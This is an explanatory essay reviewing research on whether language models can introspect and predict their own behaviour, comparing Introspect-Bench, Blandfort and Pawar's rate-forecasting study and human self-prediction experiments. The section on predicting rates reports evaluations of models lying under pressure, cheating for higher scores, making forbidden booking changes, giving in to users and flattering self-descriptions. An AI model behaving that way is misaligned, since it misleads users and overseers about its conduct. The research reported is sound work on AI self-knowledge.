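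A correct forecast does not by itself show privileged access. If Nora predicts that she will choose the concert and then does, a friend who knows her past choices might have predicted the same, and so might a stranger who knows only that most people in town prefer concerts. To find out whether Nora knows more than they do, a researcher has to compare her forecast with one from an observer who has the same information about her, and with one based only on what people in general choose.

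The researcher also needs to know how well the best possible forecaster could do. Suppose he measures how often Nora gives in to pressure on each of several topics, using 20 questions per topic. If her true rate on a topic is 30%, luck alone will typically move the measured rate by about 10 percentage points. If her true rates also vary by about 10 points from topic to topic, a forecaster who knew every true rate would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured ones. (A correlation is 1 when forecasts and results rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 when they show no tendency to do so.) Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. Without it, they can't tell whether a low correlation means that the forecaster knew little or that the subject was hard to predict.

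### Clues that anyone could use

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add a condition about computation. They say an AI system introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, someone looks at a thermometer that an experimenter has just used on her and correctly reports whether she has a fever. Her report is about herself, but it doesn't count as introspection because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

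Song and colleagues applied this idea to a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had been willing to count it as introspection when a model inferred its temperature from its own text. Song and colleagues asked four models to write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), and then to say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. When the models judged sentences without having just written them, they did no better than chance at identifying the temperature, whether the sentences were their own or another model's.

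This is a clear failure, but temperature is a hard case. The software applies temperature after the model has calculated a probability for each possible next word, so the model can learn about it only from the words that come out. A model's choices depend on its own calculations, and the model might have better access to those.

Li Ji-An and colleagues tested access to these calculations more directly. They derived labels for sentences from patterns in a model's internal activity, showed the model some labelled examples, and found that it could label new sentences correctly. However, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a simple classifier that saw only the words of the sentences did at least as well. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

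An experimenter can prevent this by changing the internal activity without changing the words. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports that the best models noticed and named a concept inserted this way about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues found that other models also often reported an insertion when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards a concept, so such reports may reflect a general sense that something is odd. The models did not have to predict a choice in either experiment.

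### People who expect to be generous

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, compared people's forecasts of their own behavior with their forecasts of other people's. In one study, students predicted some weeks before a charity flower sale whether they would buy a daffodil and what share of their fellow students would. About 83% expected to buy one, and on average they thought 56% of the others would. About 43% bought one, so the students' forecasts were too high by 40 percentage points for themselves and 13 for others.

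The students therefore predicted the behavior of people like them more accurately than their own. But these averages don't show that the students lacked privileged access. Those who said they would buy a flower may still have been more likely to buy one than those who said they wouldn't, and an observer might not have been able to tell the two groups apart. A forecaster can badly misjudge how often something happens and still identify where it is most likely to happen, so researchers have to measure the two abilities separately.

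Predicting a choice can also change what a person does. Sherman (1980), in *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction*, describes an experiment in which people said over the telephone whether they would spend three hours collecting for a charity if asked. Nearly half said they would. When someone else called later with a real request, about 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with about 4% of those who had not.

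The predictions were far too high as forecasts of what people would have done if nobody had asked them to predict, but much closer to what they did after predicting. They resemble the self-fulfilling forecasts that a compliant agent conforms to, although they came only partly true. This effect is useful to anyone who wants volunteers, but it makes self-prediction harder to study, because asking people to predict their behaviour may change the behaviour that the researcher wants to compare with the prediction.

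### Habits that players do not remove

People who play a game for points have a strong reason to know their own habits, since an opponent can exploit those habits. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul (2020) had 58 pairs of students play 300 rounds against each other. The winner of each pair finished about 19 wins ahead on average, compared with about 11 if both had played at random. Nobody can do better than chance against a random player in the long run, so the students must have had habits that their opponents exploited.

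The wins didn't come in streaks, which suggests that the winners exploited lasting habits in their opponents' play, such as a preference for rock, rather than brief patterns. The students' moves depended more on their own previous move than on their opponent's. The strongest regularity was in how a student switched from one move to the next, given the result of the last round and the previous switch. Brockbank and Vul calculated that an opponent who made perfect use of it would have won by much more than the real opponents did.

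That calculation partly reflects luck, because even 300 random moves contain accidental patterns. An opponent who knew a random player's totals in advance could expect to finish about 15 wins ahead by repeating the best reply. If the opponent instead used the best reply for each of the nine combinations of last result and previous switch, the lead would be about 44. The real players' advantage over each other doesn't have this problem, since they had to find the patterns as they played.

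The students did not predict their own moves, so the experiment tests self-knowledge only indirectly. A student who realised that she usually switched from rock to paper after losing would have had good reason to stop. Such habits lasted for 300 rounds, which suggests that the students either didn't notice them or couldn't break them.

### Predicting a single answer

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions about itself and compare every answer with what it does. The usual test goes back to Felix Binder and colleagues (2024), who in *Looking Inward* trained models to predict features of their own responses, such as the second word. As Singh and colleagues describe the result, a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information about that behaviour did.

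Singh and colleagues accept that this shows privileged access, but not that it shows introspection in their stronger sense. The model may start to work out its response and then report a feature of it, without representing its state as its own. Such a simulation is still good enough for predicting choices. Someone who finds out what she would order by imagining the menu in front of her is using a method that other people can't use as well to predict her order.

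Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether models can predict themselves without special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, two of which involve forecasts. In one, a model sees a question and has to name a particular word of the answer it would give, such as the second word. The temperature is set to 0, so the model always picks the most likely next word. In the other, it reads an ethical dilemma with two options and has to predict the probability it would give each after reasoning at length. In both tasks, it must answer at once, so it can't write out its full response first. In the remaining two tasks, models have to work out which question led to a text they wrote, and guess a secret word from clues that a copy of the same model wrote.

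Across the benchmark, models generally predicted themselves better than the other models predicted them. The reported *p*-value is 0.021, so a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

Naphade and colleagues also compared the forecasts of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, with its immediate answers to the same dilemmas. The forecasts were closer than the immediate answers to those it gave later, after reasoning. They conclude that the model has some access to the result of reasoning it hasn't yet done. But the instructions for the forecast may just have made it analyze the dilemma more carefully. They found that asking another model for a forecast spread its attention over more of the text, which they conjecture leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. Likewise, a person asked to predict her conclusion before answering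 may give a better first answer without any special knowledge of herself.

### Predicting how often

Six months later, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked each model to predict how often it would show a given behavior under different conditions. For example, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer when the user insisted on a different one, with a separate prediction for each subject, such as law or physics.

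They used nine evaluations of this kind, which also covered discrimination, lying under pressure, cheating for a higher score and breaking an employer's rules. They tested nine models from six companies, three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries. In each evaluation, they measured how well the forecasts tracked the differences between conditions.

| Forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
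|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same items (average answer) | 0.35 |
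| How other models actually behaved (average) | 0.53 |

A bare description gave models almost no help in predicting themselves. The exact items helped, but a typical forecast still reached only about 27% of its noise ceiling. Asking a model about itself showed no benefit over asking it about AI agents in general. The results were 0.24 and 0.28 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

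The figure of 0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging several answers, which cancels some of their random errors and makes self-prediction look worse than it is. A fairer comparison takes each model's answers separately. When models were given the exact items, a model's answers about itself correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The gap should have been larger if the models had been drawing on knowledge of themselves.

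Whether a model is asked about itself or about AI agents in general, its answers don't fit its own behaviour clearly better than the behaviour of others. This counts against the explanation that the two kinds of answer are equally accurate because both draw on self-knowledge, with the model answering the general question by imagining what it would do itself.

### Whether there was anything to know

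A model can't show special knowledge of itself if all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's measurable behaviour is its own with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.45 and *c* is 0.9, for example, the share is 75%.

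On a test of factual knowledge, the share was only about 4%, because all the models found the same subjects difficult, so poor self-knowledge means little there. The share was about 97% in the evaluations where a model acts as an airline's booking agent and customers press it to break the rules. The question about the model itself did better there than the question about AI agents in general. Its answers had a correlation of 0.11 with how often the model made a forbidden change to a booking, compared with −0.09 for the general question, and 0.22 with how often it passed the customer to a human, compared with 0.02. But each figure rests on only seven conditions per model, and the average of other models' answers about themselves did better for forbidden changes (0.24) and about as well for passing customers to a human (0.21).

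The models showed a few other signs of self-knowledge. When given the exact items, they made self-predictions that contained a little information missing from the average behaviour of other models. When users disputed correct answers, some models expected to hold firm in exactly the subjects where they gave in. Reversing such forecasts where earlier results called for it raised the correlation between forecasts and behaviour from 0.23 to 0.35 in one version of the test. These forecasts did contain information about the model, but only someone who had already measured its behaviour could know whether to reverse them.

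Larger models did not clearly do better. In the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had correlations 0.02 higher on average than those of the smaller models, though the margin of error allows for a real improvement of up to 0.17.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is probably between predicting a single answer and predicting a rate. When a model on Introspect-Bench has to name the second word of its answer to a question, reading the question already starts the calculation that would produce that word. No similar calculation produces the rate at which it gives in to users on questions about law or physics, because that rate depends on how it would respond to many questions, most of which it isn't reading. Similarly, Nora may find out what she would play next by imagining the next round,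 but she needs to remember many rounds to know how often she plays heads after a loss.

An experiment by Blandfort and Pawar supports this explanation. They repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues introduced, in which a model learns to predict features of its response to a single prompt. Before training, Meta's Llama 3.3 was right 45.8% of the time, barely better than the 43.2% it would have got by always guessing the most common answer. Training raised this to 73.6%. But when the model predicted its own rates from a description, the average correlation with its actual rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

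Naphade and colleagues also chose dilemmas on which models differ. They generated 750 and kept the 196 on which three models disagreed most. This is a sensible way to look for self-knowledge, since it removes cases that an observer could predict from general knowledge, but it also made the observers do worse than they would on ordinary dilemmas. The selection can't fully explain their result, though, because Blandfort and Pawar found little self-knowledge even where models differ a lot.

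The comparison with other models can also mislead. A model that always predicts its own answer, whichever model the question is about, will predict itself well and others badly without knowing anything about how they differ. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this in one of their evaluations. When they asked one model about another, its forecasts correlated more with its own behaviour (0.28) than with the other model's (0.21). Such a model still has an advantage in predicting itself, but the advantage comes from processing the question rather than from knowing what sort of model it is.

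A question about AI agents in general would help to separate these possibilities on Introspect-Bench, but the comparison that produced the *p*-value doesn't include one. The instructions for the dilemmas also include the direction to "focus on your specific biases and tendencies as an AI model", which invites general knowledge about AI models. In addition, the dilemma task compares a forecast with probabilities that the model later states, rather than choices it makes. Models may differ in how readily they state extreme numbers. If they do, a model would have an advantage in predicting itself simply because the same habits affect both its forecast and its later answers.

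Both studies can therefore be right about what they measured. A model seems to have some advantage over other models in predicting its own answer to a single question it has just read. The evidence that a model can estimate how often it behaves in a certain way is much weaker. A company that wants to know whether its model would lie under pressure is asking about a rate, so the more negative study is more relevant.

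### Answering with a policy instead of a forecast

Like the students at the flower sale, the models in the more negative study described themselves too favourably. In six of the nine evaluations, a high rate is clearly harmful. For these six, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On the test of factual knowledge, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general.

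Part of the reason seems to be that "Would you do this?" and "How often does this happen?" are different questions. In a follow-up experiment with six models, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the question was about the model itself, compared with about half when it was about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar read the replies that had changed the most and found that a model asked about itself would answer that it wouldn't do such a thing, but when asked about a typical assistant, it would explain why assistants tend to trust a confident user and then give a high number.

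Liu and Price's guest-house example helps explain this. A guest who is asked "Do you expect to order toast?" naturally answers by deciding whether to have toast. Similarly, a model's "I would not" may express what it is trying to do, or what its training taught it to say, rather than estimate what it will do. But the guest can make his answer true by ordering toast, while a model's answer in one conversation normally has no effect on what it does when a user presses it in a later one.

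Asking a model about AI agents in general, instead of about itself, removes much of the flattery without making its predictions less accurate. But the answers to the two questions rank the conditions differently, so the general question doesn't simply correct the model's answer about itself. It is a coincidence that the two are about equally accurate.

### Training a model on its own record

A model that predicts its own habits poorly could learn to predict them from measurements. Blandfort and Pawar measured how strongly each of four models leaned towards "yes" when answering various kinds of questions about itself. They then trained each model to predict how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer "yes". Before training, the correlation between the predicted and measured leaning ranged from −0.17 to 0.76. Afterwards, it was between about 0.7 and 0.95 on kinds of questions left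 out of the training.

But learning to predict themselves also changed how the models answered, much as making predictions changed the charity's volunteers. The leaning towards "yes" shifted by about 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 and by about 5 in Google's Gemma 4. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama model's predictions partly describe how it behaved before the training.

In principle, a researcher could measure the trained model again, train it on the new record, and repeat this until the record stopped changing. Nora's friend found a fixed-point forecast in the same way when she was mildly contrary, which worked because her behaviour changed less than his forecasts did. Gemma came close to a fixed point after one round. Blandfort and Pawar report only one round, so it is unknown whether models that change as much as Llama would reach one.

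The training can also make a model look more self-aware by making its behaviour more typical. On a test for discrimination, the correlation between Llama's self-predictions and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But a forecast based only on the average behaviour of other models also improved, by 0.13, because the trained model now behaved more like them. Only the remaining gain of about 0.09 might be due to self-knowledge. The models made no consistent gains on tests of factual knowledge or of giving in to users, so what they learned about themselves was narrow.

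In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trains models to report facts about their own calculations, including the probability they gave to the next word and the entropy of their next-word probabilities. The correct answers may change whenever training changes the model. If the answers come from an earlier version, the model can't get them from its present state and can learn only to guess them from the surrounding text. Geiping therefore argues for taking the answers from the current version, and he reports that models can learn this task without losing other abilities.

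Reporting a word's probability is closer to knowing one's own policy than naming a likely word is, but the probability concerns only one word at one point in a text. A model could report that probability exactly and still be unable to estimate how often it gives in to users, just as Nora might know that her next move depends on a fair coin without knowing how often she tosses one.

### Producing a probability and predicting one

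An agent's ability to predict its own probabilities differs from its ability to produce the probabilities that someone requests. Suppose a user asks a language model, in many separate conversations, to choose heads with probability 0.7 and tails otherwise, and the model also forecasts how often it will choose heads.

| Share of heads it produces | Its forecast | Follows the request | Predicts itself |
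|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | yes | yes |
| 70% | 50% | yes | no |
| 100% | 100% | no | yes |
| 100% | 70% | no | no |

If a user asks a model to choose heads 70% of the time and it always chooses heads, its choices are very easy to predict, and a correct forecast would lose nothing under log loss. A model that forecasts 70% heads because the user asked for that loses about 0.51 bits a round.

This mistake would be natural, because models can describe random behavior better than they can produce it. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which models could state the correct mixed strategy for a game but still made biased choices. An opponent could exploit such a model just as he could exploit Nora when she wrongly believed she was mixing evenly.

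Abaskohi and colleagues assembled 448 problems that require a random output. GPT-5.4 wrote 398 and a person wrote the other 50. Some problems name a distribution, some describe a situation such as a factory inspection, and others ask for a possible result of a short program or a random shuffle of a list. The researchers gave each problem to a model 100 times in separate requests and used a standard statistical test to compare the outputs with the correct distribution. No model passed on more than 40% of the problems, and most passed on less than 20%. GPT-5.4 passed on about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 5%, while a much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 with 2 billion parameters, passed on about 18%.

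These results are poor, since the test is lenient. With 100 outputs, a model fails only if the cumulative shares of its outputs differ from the correct ones by more than about 22 percentage points at some point in the distribution. A model asked for 70% heads would pass with anything from about 48% to 92% heads. Most failures must therefore involve large errors, and Abaskohi and colleagues describe some models that gave nearly the same output every time. Letting the models reason first helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

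Training can make a model's choices match a requested distribution more closely. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on requests for a single random number from a named distribution. In one method, they gave the model the correct probability for each possible next piece of the number. In the other, they showed it many numbers drawn at random from the distribution. Both methods typically reduced the error to between a quarter and a half of its original size, even for types of distribution that the models hadn't trained on. The models also gave more varied answers when asked for things like a random city, but some got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

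Such training might also make a model's forecasts of itself more accurate. If the model reliably does what the request says, it can predict its own probabilities by reading the request. But an observer who reads the same request can make the same forecast, so this would not be privileged access.
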